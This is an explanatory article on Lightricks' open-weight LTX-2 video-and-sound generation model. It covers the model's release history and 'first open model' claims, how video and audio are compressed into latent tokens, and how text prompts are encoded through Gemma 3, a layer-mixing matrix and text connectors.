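# LTX-2: the open-weight model for video with sound that Lightricks released in January 2026

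## What LTX-2 is and how it came to be released

LTX-2 is an artificial-intelligence model that generates video with sound. A user describes a scene in writing, and the model produces a clip of up to 20 seconds with speech, background noise, sound effects and music. Lightricks, a software company in Jerusalem, published it in the first week of January 2026. Anyone can download it and, with a good enough graphics card, run it at home. The model has 19 billion parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what it does. *LTX-2*, the company's technical paper (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026), reports that 14 billion of them handle the picture and 5 billion handle the sound.

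Lightricks, founded in 2013, became known for its phone apps, especially Facetune, which retouches selfies. According to GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model*, about 100 of its roughly 400 employees still worked on the consumer apps when LTX-2 was released, and the rest worked on the model and on LTX Studio, a video-production platform for professionals. The company has raised $335 million from Insight Partners, Goldman Sachs and others, far less than Google and OpenAI can spend on their competing video models.

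In *LTX-2 Is Now Open Source*, the company's release post, Johnson writes that the download includes the full model and a distilled version, which gets similar results with far less computation. It also includes several LoRAs (small add-on sets of weights that adapt the model to a style or task) and a trainer, the software for making such adaptations.

LTX-2 is an open-weight release, which means people can download the trained parameters and run them under the accompanying licence. Lightricks calls it "open source", but strictly that term requires a licence that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not allow particular users to be excluded. Lightricks requires companies with annual revenue of $10 million or more to buy a separate licence. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), an academic project that grades such releases, had already noted that the licence for the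 company's previous video model lacked the Initiative's approval. The LTX-2 licence also leaves out the training data, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

### Latents, tokens and noise

Suppose the prompt asks for a person speaking in a street, and the clip is to last five seconds at 24 frames per second and 768 by 512 pixels. The clip has 121 frames, and with three colour values per pixel, the picture alone takes about 143 million numbers. A network that worked on all of them directly would be far too slow, so models of this kind work on a compressed version of the clip and expand it at the end.

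A variational autoencoder, or VAE, compresses the video. Half of this network, the encoder, turns video into a much smaller set of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, turns those numbers back into video. Engineers train the halves together on real clips until the output looks like the input. The compressed form is called the latent, and its units are called tokens. In LTX-Video, the predecessor whose latent space LTX-2 builds on, one token stands for a block 32 pixels wide, 32 pixels high and 8 frames long. Each block contains 8,192 pixels, which the model represents with 128 numbers (HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues, 2025, *LTX-Video*). The street clip shrinks to 6,144 tokens, one of which might cover the corner of the speaker's mouth for a third of a second.

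LTX-2 uses a separate VAE for sound. Each audio token covers about a twenty-fifth of a second, so the voice and background traffic in a five-second clip together take up about 125 tokens, far fewer than the picture does.

The number of tokens matters so much because the network that does the generating is a transformer, the same kind of network that underlies chatbots. Its central operation, attention, lets every token draw on every other. The computation this takes grows with the square of the number of tokens, so halving the tokens cuts it to about a quarter.

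What makes it a *diffusion* transformer is the task it trains on. Engineers take the latent of a real clip, z₀, and blend it with random noise, ε:

zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

The blend is the clean clip at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network receives the blend, the value of t and a written description of the clip, and must predict the direction from the blend to the clean latent. After enough examples, it can do this at any noise level.

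To generate the street scene, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1. It uses the network's estimate to remove part of the noise, then feeds the slightly cleaner latent back into the network. Each pass is a denoising step. HaCohen and colleagues used 20 steps in their speed test of LTX-Video. Early on, the noise hides everything except the broad layout, such as where the speaker stands and where the road runs, and details such as the face and the shop signs appear later. In LTX-2, the picture and sound tokens go through these steps together and exchange information at each one, so the lips and the words take shape together. After the last step, the decoders turn the two latents into frames and a soundtrack.

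### From LTX-Video to LTX-2

Lightricks released LTX-Video in November 2024. It had just under 2 billion parameters and produced silent clips. Its selling point was speed. On an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor, it generated five seconds of video in two seconds. A version with 13 billion parameters followed in May 2025.

That larger model is probably the direct ancestor of LTX-2. In the conclusion of their paper, HaCohen and colleagues describe LTX-2 as a pretrained video transformer of 13 billion parameters to which they added an audio stream of 3 billion. In the abstract, the figures are 14 billion and 5 billion. The researchers do not explain the difference, though the layers that connect picture and sound may account for some of it. Everywhere else, Lightricks gives the total as 19 billion, the sum of the figures in the abstract.

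The company announced LTX-2 on 23 October 2025. At that point customers could use it only through Lightricks' own platform and through an API, which lets software request clips from the company's servers. Clips could be up to 10 seconds long. Lightricks (2025) promised the weights "later this fall" in one paragraph of its press release and "later this year" in another. *Introducing LTX-2*, Johnson's post on the company's blog, gave the weights' release date as late November 2025 under one heading and January 2026 under another. Either the company already had doubts about November, or somebody later corrected one passage and missed the other.

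Lightricks did not release the weights in November. It gave no reason then or in January, when Johnson wrote only that the company was following through on its commitment. Two details are small clues, though neither explains the delay. The January post says the October announcement happened "earlier this year", which fits a text drafted in December for a release that then slipped again. The maximum clip length also doubled between the two announcements, from 10 seconds to 20, so work on the system may well have continued through the autumn.

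Sources give two release dates for LTX-2. Lightricks' *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026) is dated 5 January 2026 and refers to the model as released that day. Lightricks announced the model publicly on 6 January, to coincide with the CES trade show in Las Vegas, and accounts such as Introl's *LTX-2* use the later date. Most likely, the legal text and the files were ready a day before the announcement.

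Zeev Farbman, co-founder and then chief executive of Lightricks, offered a reason of principle for giving away a model that is expensive to train. In remarks that appear in The Decoder's *Lightricks open-sources AI video model LTX-2, challenges Sora and Veo*, he argued that closed APIs cannot give professionals the control they need, and worried that if AI extends human creativity, "someone else will own my augmentation".

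There is also a commercial reason, which Farbman explained in an August 2026 interview for Globes' *Lightricks spinoff uses video to train robots* (2026). Small firms and researchers build on the model for free, and the company starts charging them once they outgrow the revenue limit. An online video service might then pay a share of what it earns with the model, and an animation studio might pay a fee based on how much it produces. Farbman estimates that training costs about $50 million a year, so the plan depends on some of those users becoming large.

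### The claim to be first

Most open video models in 2025 generated video without sound. To get sound, users had to add audio with a second model, or start with a recording and generate video to match it. Google's Veo 3 generated both at once and had become the standard comparison for other models, but Google kept its weights and most of its methods private. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. It added synchronized sound and dialogue, as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported, and people used it through an invitation-only app. Neither company let users run its model on their own machines.

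Lightricks presented LTX-2 as the first open alternative. How well that stands up depends heavily on the wording, and the company used several.

Ovi, a model from the chatbot company Character AI and Yale University, came out about three weeks before Lightricks announced LTX-2 and about three months before anyone could download LTX-2. *Ovi* (Low, Wang and Katyal, 2025), a paper dated 29 September 2025, describes an 11-billion-parameter system that generates picture and sound in a single pass, using two equal networks that exchange information throughout. Its clips lasted five seconds at 720 by 720 pixels. The project page, Character AI's *Ovi*, offers the full weights and the code to run them.

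The broad claim that LTX-2 was the first open model to support native audio and video generation together is therefore false. It appears in the GamesBeat report, and an Introl headline said much the same. The October press release's description of LTX-2 as the "first complete open-source AI video foundation model" is no more accurate. "Complete" could mean many things, but LTX-2 had no public weights that day, while Ovi did.

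Farbman's own claim in January was narrower. In a statement printed by GamesBeat, he called LTX-2 "the first truly open audio-video model" and tied this to the publication of the training code alongside the weights, and to a design meant for consumer graphics cards. The training code is a real difference from Ovi, whose makers announced only weights and inference code (the code for running a finished model). Studios need a way to train the model if they want their own characters in it. But Low and colleagues mention earlier open attempts at joint generation, among them UniVerse-1, which joined an existing video model to an existing music model. Although they thought little of the results, a poor model can still be open, so Farbman's narrower claim would have to hold against those projects too.

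Johnson made a more specific claim, that LTX-2 was the first open-weight model to produce 20 seconds of synchronized picture and sound in 4K at up to 50 frames per second. This is plausible given that Ovi's clips last five seconds, but LTX-2 generates its clips at a much lower resolution and enlarges them afterwards.

HaCohen and colleagues were more careful than the marketing and did not call LTX-2 the first of its kind. They cite Ovi as a "concurrent" open-source effort and argue that the field still lacked an open model that was both efficient and of high quality. Their claim about efficiency and quality is more interesting than a claim to be first, because a three-month lead would matter little to somebody choosing a model today.

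### Later versions and the split from Lightricks

| Date | Version | Parameters | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | LTX-Video | just under 2 billion | Silent video, faster than playback on an H100 |
| May 2025 | LTX-Video 13B | 13 billion | A larger silent model |
| October 2025 | LTX-2, hosted only | 19 billion | Sound and picture together, up to 10 seconds |
| January 2026 | LTX-2, open weights | 19 billion | Clips up to 20 seconds, with a trainer |
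| March 2026 | LTX-2.3 | 22 billion | A desktop video editor alongside the model |
| August 2026 | LTX-2.5 | 22 billion | Several connected shots in one clip |

LTX-2.5, which ComfyUI Wiki's *LTX-2.5* (2026) reported on 11 August, changed the most. Earlier versions produced one continuous shot, but LTX-2.5 can show the speaker in the street from a distance and then cut to a close-up with the same face, voice and light. Lightricks' model card, *LTX-2.5*, also lists a new decoder and a newer language model for processing the prompt.

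In June 2026 Lightricks announced that it would split into two companies, one with Facetune and the other profitable apps, and one with the video models, called LTX and led by Farbman. Globes reported in August that the split involved 75 layoffs and about 25 new AI jobs, and that the parties expected to complete it by the end of the year if the Israel Tax Authority approved.

LTX now wants to sell its models for training robots as well as for making films. Farbman argues that a system that can predict the next frames of a video can also predict what will happen when a robot moves its arm. The system could take in readings from touch or temperature sensors as images, with each pixel representing a pressure or a temperature. LTX would pay for the expensive general training, and robotics start-ups would adapt the result to their own machines. So far this is mostly a plan. The model card calls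 LTX-2.5 an "open world model", one that predicts how a situation will unfold, but describes video with sound as its established use and robotics as still developing.

LTX-2.5 was still the newest version in early December 2026. LTX's *API Changelog* (2026) lists several editing tools added through the autumn, for jobs such as enlarging a video or blending an object into a shot, but no new model. The next entry, LTX's *December 4, 2026* (2026), adds a tool that carries a change made to one still through the rest of a clip. *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* (Corvoysier, 2026) describes how an engineer at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, chose LTX-2.5 in late November to try video with sound on a new Amazon chip. LTX removed the original LTX-2 from its own hosted API on 16 August, so anyone who still wants that version has to run the downloaded weights or find another host that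 does.

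## How video and sound are compressed into tokens

LTX-2 uses the same block size as LTX-Video, 32 by 32 pixels and 8 frames, and turns each block into one token. With three colour values per pixel, a block contains 24,576 numbers and its token contains 128, so the latent is 192 times smaller than the video.

Other models of the time compressed video much less. In the LTX-Video paper, HaCohen and colleagues compared several whose VAEs reduced a block of 8 by 8 pixels and 4 or 8 frames to 16 numbers, a compression ratio of 48 or 96. These models then joined each square of four neighbouring blocks into one token, a step called patchifying. Even then, each token covered only 1,024 or 2,048 pixels, compared with 8,192 in LTX-Video.

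Patchifying shortens the sequence of tokens but doesn't remove repetition. The joined token is four lists of numbers placed end to end, and where the picture shows a plain wall, the four lists are nearly the same. Lightricks moved the grouping to the start of the encoder so that the rest of the encoder could remove the repetition. LTX-2's encoder first groups pixels into squares of 4 by 4. Then one stage halves the width and height, one halves the number of frames, and two more halve all three.

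To check whether this worked, HaCohen and colleagues encoded 128 video samples and measured the correlations between the 128 channels (the positions in each token's list of numbers). Many channels were strongly correlated early in training. By the end, the correlations were close to zero, so the channels had largely stopped repeating one another.

Getting the network to use all 128 channels required another fix. VAE training includes a penalty that pushes the latents towards random noise, which keeps them in a range that a diffusion model can easily generate. With so many channels, the network can greatly reduce the penalty by letting a few of them carry only noise. HaCohen and colleagues made all the channels share a single variance, which spread the effect of the penalty evenly.

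### Why a clip has 121 frames and a height of 704

The encoder is a stack of three-dimensional convolutions, small filters that slide across the width, height and duration of the clip and combine each value with its neighbours. The filters are causal, so they use the current and earlier frames but never later ones. Nothing comes before the first frame, so the encoder gives it a latent frame of its own. After that, every eight frames become one latent frame.

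HaCohen and colleagues tried causal and non-causal encoders and found the non-causal one easier to train for accurate reconstruction. They chose the causal one anyway because it handles still images well. A photograph is a video with one frame, so Lightricks could train on photographs and videos together, and a user can supply a picture as the first frame of a clip. LTX-2's decoder is not causal, so it can use later frames when it rebuilds an earlier one.

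This arrangement limits the sizes a user can ask for. Lightricks' *LTX-Core*, the documentation for the model's code, gives the number of latent frames for a clip of F frames as

F′ = 1 + (F − 1) / 8

F must therefore be one more than a multiple of 8, such as 113, 121 or 129. The width and height must be multiples of 32.

Take the scene of the person speaking in the street, this time at 1280 by 704 pixels and 25 frames per second. With 121 frames it lasts 4.84 seconds. It has 1 + 120/8 = 16 latent frames, each 1280/32 = 40 tokens wide and 704/32 = 22 tokens high, so the whole picture takes

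16 × 40 × 22 = 14,080 tokens.

The height is 704 because the more usual 720 is not divisible by 32. For exactly 720 lines, Lightricks' *LTX-2 Model Card* recommends padding the picture to 736 and cropping the result. Similarly, 1080 lines become 1088. An exactly five-second clip at 25 frames per second would have 125 frames, so the user has to choose 121 or 129 frames, or trim the end.

The first frame is compressed separately and takes 880 tokens, as many as each later group of eight frames. The ratio for this clip is therefore about 181 to 1, slightly below the nominal 192 to 1, and it gets closer to 192 as clips get longer.

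The table shows roughly how many tokens the same clip would need with the block sizes that the LTX-Video paper lists for four other models, assuming those models also encode the first frame separately.

| Model | Block that the VAE compresses | Numbers per block | Compression | Pixels per token | Tokens for the street clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX | 8 × 8 pixels, 4 frames | 16 | 1:48 | 1,024 | about 109,000 |
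| MovieGen, PyramidFlow | 8 × 8 pixels, 8 frames | 16 | 1:96 | 2,048 | about 56,000 |
| LTX-Video, LTX-2 | 32 × 32 pixels, 8 frames | 128 | 1:192 | 8,192 | 14,080 |

Attention would take about 60 times as much computation with 109,000 tokens as with 14,080. This is a large part of the reason LTX-2 runs much faster than Wan2.2.

A user can fix a picture in the middle of a clip, for example to make the speaker reach a particular pose. Hugging Face's guide to LTX-2 warns that the eight frames around that point will tend to stand still, because the picture fills the whole latent frame that encodes them. A picture at the start of the clip should avoid this, since the first latent frame covers only one frame of video.

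### Lost detail and how the decoder fills it in

A list of 128 numbers can describe the colour of the speaker's hair, the way it falls and how it moves over a third of a second, but not every strand. HaCohen and colleagues wrote in the LTX-Video paper that, at this level of compression, some fine detail "must instead be generated". The decoder has to produce strands that look right but may not match the original.

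If engineers train the decoder only on how far each pixel is from the original, its safest output is a blurry average of all the plausible strands. To avoid this, HaCohen and colleagues combined the pixel score with three others. One of these compares the features that an image-recognition network picks out in the original and decoded videos. Another uses wavelets, a mathematical method of separating coarse structure from fine detail, to give errors in fine detail more weight.

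The third score comes from a second network, the discriminator, trained to tell real video from the decoder's output. Normally a discriminator receives one sample at a time and classifies it as real or fake. That is difficult with a blurry patch, because a real camera also blurs whatever is out of focus. HaCohen and colleagues gave the discriminator the original and the reconstruction of the same clip side by side and trained it to pick out the original. It therefore no longer penalises the decoder for blurring a background that was already blurred in the original. In their published example, a frame with fast motion and intricate detail, this removed most of the visible artefacts that the ordinary method left.

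LTX-Video's decoder had one more job, which was to perform the last denoising step. After 20 or 40 steps the transformer's latent is still not perfectly clean, and a decoder that has only ever received clean latents can turn the leftover noise into visible flaws. HaCohen and colleagues trained the decoder on noisy latents as well. Given a latent zₜ with noise level t, the decoder D learned to produce the clean video x₀ directly:

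x₀ = D(zₜ, t), for t between 0 and 0.2

The transformer can then stop slightly early and leave the rest of the denoising to the decoder, which works in pixels and so can add detail that the latent can't hold. In an internal company survey, people strongly preferred videos decoded at t = 0.05 to videos that the transformer had denoised completely, especially where there was a lot of movement. But HaCohen and colleagues gave neither the number of participants nor the size of the preference.

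Lightricks left this feature out of LTX-2. The decoder it published in January 2026 doesn't take a noise level as input, so the transformer has to finish the denoising by itself. HaCohen and colleagues give no reason in the LTX-2 paper. They may have found that a larger transformer left less noise behind, or that the extra step caused problems.

*TurboVSR* (2025), a paper from outside Lightricks on a system for sharpening low-resolution video, compared LTX-Video's version of the VAE with the one from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, which compresses much less. When the researchers passed the same videos through both, LTX-Video's reconstructions were further from the originals, but the missing detail was hard to spot because the decoder had filled the gaps with something plausible. The researchers had chosen LTX-Video's VAE for their own system, which gave them some reason to judge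 it favorably.

In March 2026, Farbman of Lightricks conceded in *LTX-2.3 and LTX Desktop* that hair and edges in the earlier versions had been "softer than we would have liked them", most of all at low resolutions. This is to be expected when each token covers a block of fixed size. A speaker's face that is 320 pixels wide spans ten tokens, but at half the resolution it spans only five.

Plausible detail is good enough for hair or leaves, because nobody knows what the original looked like, but it is a bigger problem for small lettering or a product label, which a viewer can compare with the real thing.

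### From sound wave to audio token

The audio encoder works on mel spectrograms rather than the sound wave itself. To make them, it converts the recording to stereo at 16 kHz, meaning 16,000 measurements per second for each channel, and then turns each channel into its own spectrogram. A spectrogram is a chart with time along one axis and pitch along the other, and each cell records how strong the sound is at that moment and pitch. The mel scale spaces the pitches roughly as people hear them, with narrow bands for low sounds and wide bands for high ones. LTX-2 uses 64 bands and makes a new column every hundredth of a second.

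The audio VAE compresses the two charts together. It merges every four columns into one, which gives 25 tokens per second, and reduces the 64 bands to 16. Each of the 16 bands has 8 numbers, so a token has 16 × 8 = 128, as many as a video token. Like the video encoder, the audio encoder is causal, so it uses only the present and the past.

LTX-2 compresses sound much less than video. A twenty-fifth of a second of stereo sound at 16 kHz contains 1,280 measurements, and the token that represents it is only ten times smaller. Lightricks can use lighter compression here because sound contains so little data to begin with. The street clip needs about 121 audio tokens, fewer than one for every hundred video tokens.

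After denoising, the audio decoder turns the latent back into two spectrograms, and a network called a vocoder turns those into a sound wave. A spectrogram records the strength of each frequency band but not the phase, which is where each wave is in its cycle at a given moment. The vocoder has to supply the phase, and errors in it tend to make voices sound metallic or buzzy.

LTX-2's vocoder is a version of HiFi-GAN, a 2020 network designed for speech. HaCohen and colleagues changed it to produce both stereo channels together, which helps keep a speaker's voice in the same place between left and right. They doubled the number of channels inside the network to handle the extra work, and trained it to produce 24 kHz sound from a spectrogram made at 16 kHz.

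A digital recording can only contain frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so LTX-2's 24 kHz soundtrack has nothing above 12 kHz. Young people can hear up to about 20 kHz, and film soundtracks normally use 48 kHz sampling to cover that range. LTX-2's soundtrack loses the shimmer of a cymbal, the top of a sharp "s" and some of the hiss of rain. Dialogue is little affected, because most of what makes speech intelligible is far lower. Converting the finished file to 48 kHz makes it fit a film project but does not restore the missing sound.

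The real limit is lower, because a recording sampled at 16 kHz contains nothing above 8 kHz. The latent doesn't either, so the vocoder has to estimate everything between 8 and 12 kHz in the finished soundtrack. The estimate can be good, since a crisp consonant below 8 kHz usually continues above it. Lightricks warns in its model card that audio without speech may be of lower quality, but doesn't give a cause. The training data may matter more than the vocoder, though rain and cymbals do lose more to these limits than voices do.

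### Why picture and sound have separate latents

LTX-2 uses separate VAEs to compress picture and sound into separate sets of tokens. The most obvious difficulty with using one VAE and a shared set of tokens is timing. At 25 frames per second, a video token covers 0.32 seconds, long enough for a whole syllable, while an audio token covers 0.04 seconds. Shared tokens short enough for speech would multiply the number needed for the picture, while longer ones would each have to encode a lot of sound.

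The transformer needs three coordinates for each video token, two for its place in the frame and one for its time, but only the time for an audio token. HaCohen and colleagues add that separate latents let them choose the compression for each medium and how much of the transformer to devote to it.

Compressing video and sound separately also helps with editing. Someone with a silent clip of the street can encode it, hold the video latent fixed and generate only the sound. Similarly, the model can generate video of a speaker to go with a recorded speech. However, the compression does not match lip movements to words, so the transformer has to do all the matching.

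### What LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 changed

For LTX-2.3, Lightricks rebuilt the video VAE and trained it on better data. The block size and the 128 numbers per token stayed the same, so a clip has as many tokens as before, but those numbers now encode the video differently. The transformer generates latents in the VAE's encoding, so Lightricks had to train it on the new latents too. Farbman promised sharper hair and edges at every resolution and less need for sharpening afterwards.

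Lightricks changed the sound by removing clips with silence, noise and other faults from the training data and by replacing the vocoder. The new vocoder has an extra stage for what RunComfy, a service for running such models, calls bandwidth extension. According to the settings in a copy of LTX-2.3 from the Hugging Face user OzzyGT, the vocoder first produces sound at 16 kHz, then makes a new, finer spectrogram from that sound and uses it to generate a version at 48 kHz. This removes the 12 kHz ceiling, but the vocoder now has to estimate all audible frequencies above 8 kHz.

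LTX-2.5 brought diffusion back into the video decoder, and took it much further than LTX-Video had. Users can now choose either a convolutional decoder, like the one in LTX-2, or a full diffusion model that starts with pixel noise and removes it, guided by the latent. LTX lists better faces, lettering and fast motion among the benefits of the diffusion decoder, but gives no measurements.

SGLang, a program for running models on servers, supports both decoders, and its documentation describes the new one as recovering detail that a convolutional decoder tends to smooth away. "Recovering" overstates it, because both decoders start from the same latents, and any extra strands of hair come from what the diffusion decoder learned in training. *LTX 2.5 Diffusers*, Lightricks' guide to running the model with Hugging Face's Diffusers library, notes that the decoder generates its own random noise,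 so the user must fix the random seed to get the same result twice. A different seed could slightly change details such as the speaker's hair.

The diffusion decoder is also slower and needs more memory. To save memory, it can process the clip in overlapping tiles, but it denoises each tile separately, so the result differs a little from decoding the whole clip at once. SGLang and the Diffusers library use the convolutional decoder by default, while the example commands in Lightricks' model card for LTX-2.5 load the diffusion decoder. Two people following the instructions for different software may therefore get visibly different pictures from the same model.

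LTX-2.5 appears to have kept the latents of LTX-2.3. It still uses the older version's latent upscalers and follows the same rules about frame counts and picture sizes. In *M5 VAE Errors*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user reported that the new VAEs crashed on Apple's M5 chip but that the LTX-2.3 VAEs worked in their place, which is also some evidence that the latents are the same. Another user traced the fault to a number format in the diffusion decoder that Apple's graphics software does not support.

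This makes one of Lightricks' claims about LTX-2.5 hard to interpret. According to the model card, the model no longer locks "every scene to one compression rate" and spends more computation on complex scenes. If the old decoder can decode the new latents, the blocks are probably still 32 by 32 pixels and 8 frames, and the variation is elsewhere in the process, but Lightricks does not explain where.

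LTX-2.5 also preserves more detail in pictures that users supply as a first frame. Before encoding such a picture, the software applies video compression to it so that it resembles the clips in the training data. According to SGLang's documentation, the compression setting was 33 for LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 and is 18 for LTX-2.5, where lower numbers preserve more detail.

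## How the text prompt is read

The transformer works with numbers, so the software has to encode the prompt as well as the picture and sound. Suppose the prompt for the street clip is *A woman in a red coat stands at a bus stop and says, "The last bus has gone," in a soft Scottish accent.* Few viewers will mind if the coat comes out a slightly different red, but the soundtrack has to contain five particular words in the right order.

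HaCohen and colleagues considered text handling critical for good speech. They put three components between the prompt and the transformer: a language model, a feature extractor that collects numbers from all of the language model's layers, and a text connector that refines them.

### From words to numbers

Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight language model from Google, processes the prompt first. Its 12 billion parameters are in addition to LTX-2's 19 billion and add a lot to the memory the system needs. Gemma handles many languages, and Lightricks lists nine on the LTX-2 model card, though speech is less accurate in languages that were rare in the training data.

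Gemma splits the prompt into text tokens, which are words or parts of words. LTX-2 uses the numbers that Gemma's layers compute for these tokens, whereas a chatbot would use Gemma to write a reply by predicting one token after another. According to the settings Lightricks published, each text token has 49 lists of 3,840 numbers, one from before the first layer and one from each of the 48 layers.

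HaCohen and colleagues write the shape of this collection as [B, T, D, L]. B is the number of prompts in the batch, T the number of text tokens, D the 3,840 numbers in each list and L the 49 lists. The feature extractor reduces it in three steps:

1. For each layer, it subtracts the average over all the tokens and channels and rescales the result. Otherwise, layers with large numbers would swamp the others.
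2. It places each token's 49 lists end to end, which changes the shape to [B, T, D × L]. Each token now has 188,160 numbers.
3. It multiplies them by a learned matrix, W, which brings each token back to 3,840 numbers.

If h₁ to h₄₉ are the scaled lists for one token, the result is

c = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + W₄₉h₄₉

where W₁ to W₄₉ are the blocks of W that apply to each layer. W has about 720 million entries, so it can take some channels from one layer and other channels from another. A plain average of the layers is the special case in which every block just divides its list by 49.

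HaCohen and colleagues trained W together with the transformer in a brief first stage, minimising the squared error in the direction the network predicts. They kept Gemma frozen throughout, and afterwards froze W too. They write that the joint training improved overall quality, but give no figure and do not explain why they stopped training W. With both frozen, the features for a training caption never change, so the company could compute them once and store them.

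### Why the last layer is a poor source

A language model learns to predict the next token, and its last layers specialise in that. In those layers, the numbers that represent "bus" in the woman's line may depend more on which words could follow it than on what "bus" means.

*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for pictures. The researchers trained 27 image generators with the same design and training data, changing only the text encoder or how they took features from it. Each generator made pictures for 1,600 prompts, and GPT-4o scored how well each picture matched its prompt. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, a language model of the same general kind as Gemma, and for T5-XXL, an older encoder that many image and video generators use.

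| Encoder | Features used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Before the first layer | 0.375 |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | Second-to-last layer | 0.710 |
| Mistral-7B | Last layer | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of all layers | 0.731 |
| Mistral-7B | Average of all layers, normalised first | 0.769 |
| T5-XXL | Last layer | 0.741 |

Mistral did worse than T5 when using only its last layer, but better when averaging all its layers. The gain was largest for prompts involving differences and comparisons, such as one in which only the largest tomato is red. T5 gained almost nothing from averaging. This fits the explanation, because T5's encoder does not have to predict the next token.

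These results support using every layer, but not necessarily a learned matrix. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Semantic Routing*, using a diffusion transformer and a newer language model. The second-to-last layer scored 75.0 and a plain average of all layers scored 76.8. Learning a weight for each layer did not improve on the plain average, scoring 76.3. The best score, 79.1, came from giving each block of the diffusion transformer its own mixture of layers, which LTX-2 does not do. W is far more flexible than one weight per layer and may well beat a plain average, but HaCohen and colleagues do not compare the two.

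Both studies scored still pictures, and generating speech may require different information from the layers. HaCohen and colleagues say the early layers carry "raw phonetics". That description is loose, since Google trained Gemma 3 on text and pictures rather than sound, but the early layers do stay close to the exact words. A model that has to speak the line "the last bus" needs those exact words, even though an image generator can treat "the final bus" as the same thing.

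### One-way attention and the text connector

Gemma's attention lets each text token draw on the tokens before it but not those after it, which suits a model that writes from left to right. In the street prompt, the accent comes after the quotation, so the features for "The last bus has gone" contain nothing about a soft Scottish voice. Similarly, the features for "woman" contain nothing about her coat. The full sequence contains all this information, but the diffusion transformer would have to put it together while also generating the clip.

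The text connector does some of this work beforehand. It is a small transformer whose attention runs in both directions, so the features for the spoken words can include information about the accent. LTX-2 has one connector for video and one for audio, each with two blocks. Both receive the same output of W, but HaCohen and colleagues trained them together with the main network, so each could learn to keep what its medium needs. According to Lightricks' documentation, the video version of the prompt has 4,096 numbers per token and the audio version has 2,048.

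The woman's line therefore reaches the picture and the sound in two different forms. This makes sense, because the picture must show her mouth moving and the sound must include her accent, but HaCohen and colleagues do not examine what the two connectors learned to do differently.

### What the "thinking tokens" are

The software pads short prompts to a fixed length, which is 1,024 text tokens by default in Hugging Face's version. The street prompt takes up about 30 of these tokens, and the rest are padding. The connector replaces the padding with what HaCohen and colleagues call thinking tokens.

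Each thinking token starts as a list of numbers that the model learned in training, and this list is the same for every prompt. Each connector has 128 thinking tokens, and the software presumably repeats the set to fill the space, since 1,024 is eight times 128. These tokens exchange information with the words in the connector's two blocks, so their content then depends on the prompt. The diffusion transformer receives them along with the words.

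Thinking tokens work as spare storage, so "learnable registers", the term in Lightricks' code, is a better name. They do not provide the kind of reasoning found in a reasoning chatbot, which writes out intermediate steps, can correct them, and usually takes longer over a harder question. The tokens are not text, and the connector processes them in the same two blocks whether the prompt is easy or hard. HaCohen and colleagues list the lack of explicit reasoning among the model's limitations.

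They suggest that the extra tokens may hold a summary of the whole prompt, or details the user left out that are easier to settle at the level of meaning than in pixels or sound. In the street clip, one such detail might be whether it is raining.

Two other papers make the idea reasonable, though neither tested LTX-2. *Padding Tone* (2025) found that image generators with a frozen text encoder, like the one in LTX-2, ignore the padding in the encoder's output, although some designs still use the padding for storage during diffusion. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that fixed tokens received much of the attention from the image even though they held little information about the prompt.

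### The evidence on speech

HaCohen and colleagues claim that the thinking tokens led to "significantly improved phonetic accuracy in speech" and better handling of complex prompts. The obvious test would be an ablation, in which engineers train the model with and without the tokens and compare the results. For speech, they could count the words each version gets wrong.

The LTX-2 paper has no such ablation and no word error rate. It also doesn't compare Gemma with another encoder, all the layers with only the last one, or results with and without the connector. Its experiments cover people's overall preferences between clips, a public ranking of the video without sound, and speed. The claim is plausible, especially as the studies of image generators found real gains from better text features. But it is unknown how large the effect on speech is, or how much of it comes from the thinking tokens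 rather than from Gemma or W.

### Why the wording matters so much

In LTX-2, Gemma only encodes the prompt and does not work out what the user wants from a rough request, as a chatbot would. The rest of the network learned how to use the encoded text from captions of real clips. Those captions are long and literal, describing movement, light and camera work and transcribing dialogue along with the speaker's language and accent. A prompt written in the same style resembles the captions used in training.

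This explains much of the official advice. LTX's *Prompting Guide* recommends the present tense, quotation marks around speech, a stated language and accent where needed, and four to eight sentences for a simple shot. If a prompt says only that a woman complains about missing her bus, the model has to make up her words. The guide also recommends showing emotion through physical signs instead of naming it. HaCohen and colleagues kept emotional interpretation out of their captions, so "her shoulders drop" should work better than "she is sad".

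Lightricks lists sensitivity to prompting style as a limitation of LTX-2.5. LTX advises against pasting in prompts written for other video models, because the tags and shot lists in them tend to work less well.

A user called kabachuha gave a good example in *Any chance for a bigger text encoder*, a discussion on the Hugging Face page for LTX-2.5. The prompt asked for cola to pour out of a parked car, a bear in a T-shirt to climb in, and the car to drift and crash into some bushes. It also contained phrases such as "audio-reactive motion" and "High dynamic range", and the result was poor. Another participant cut those phrases, put each event on its own line, and specified which side the bear came from and which seat it took. They ran the new prompt with the same standard workflow and called the result decent and accurate. One prompt is weak evidence, since a different random seed can also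 fix a failed clip, but these are the changes one would expect to help, given the captions.

The advice on layout is less settled. In the instructions that accompany its code, Lightricks asks for a single flowing paragraph of no more than 200 words, with the main action first. LTX's newer guide keeps the paragraph for simple shots but suggests a screenplay layout for scenes with dialogue or precise timing. Another user in the same discussion rejected the single paragraph altogether and reported that putting each event on its own line had worked since the original LTX-2. All three put events in the order they happen, which probably matters more than the line breaks.

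### Automatic prompt enhancement

Users who don't want to write a long description can have a language model do it. In LTX-2 and LTX-2.3, Gemma 3 can first work like a chatbot, following standing instructions to expand the prompt into a detailed scene, and then encode the longer text. Given only "a woman misses her bus", it might add her coat, the street, the light and the sound of traffic.

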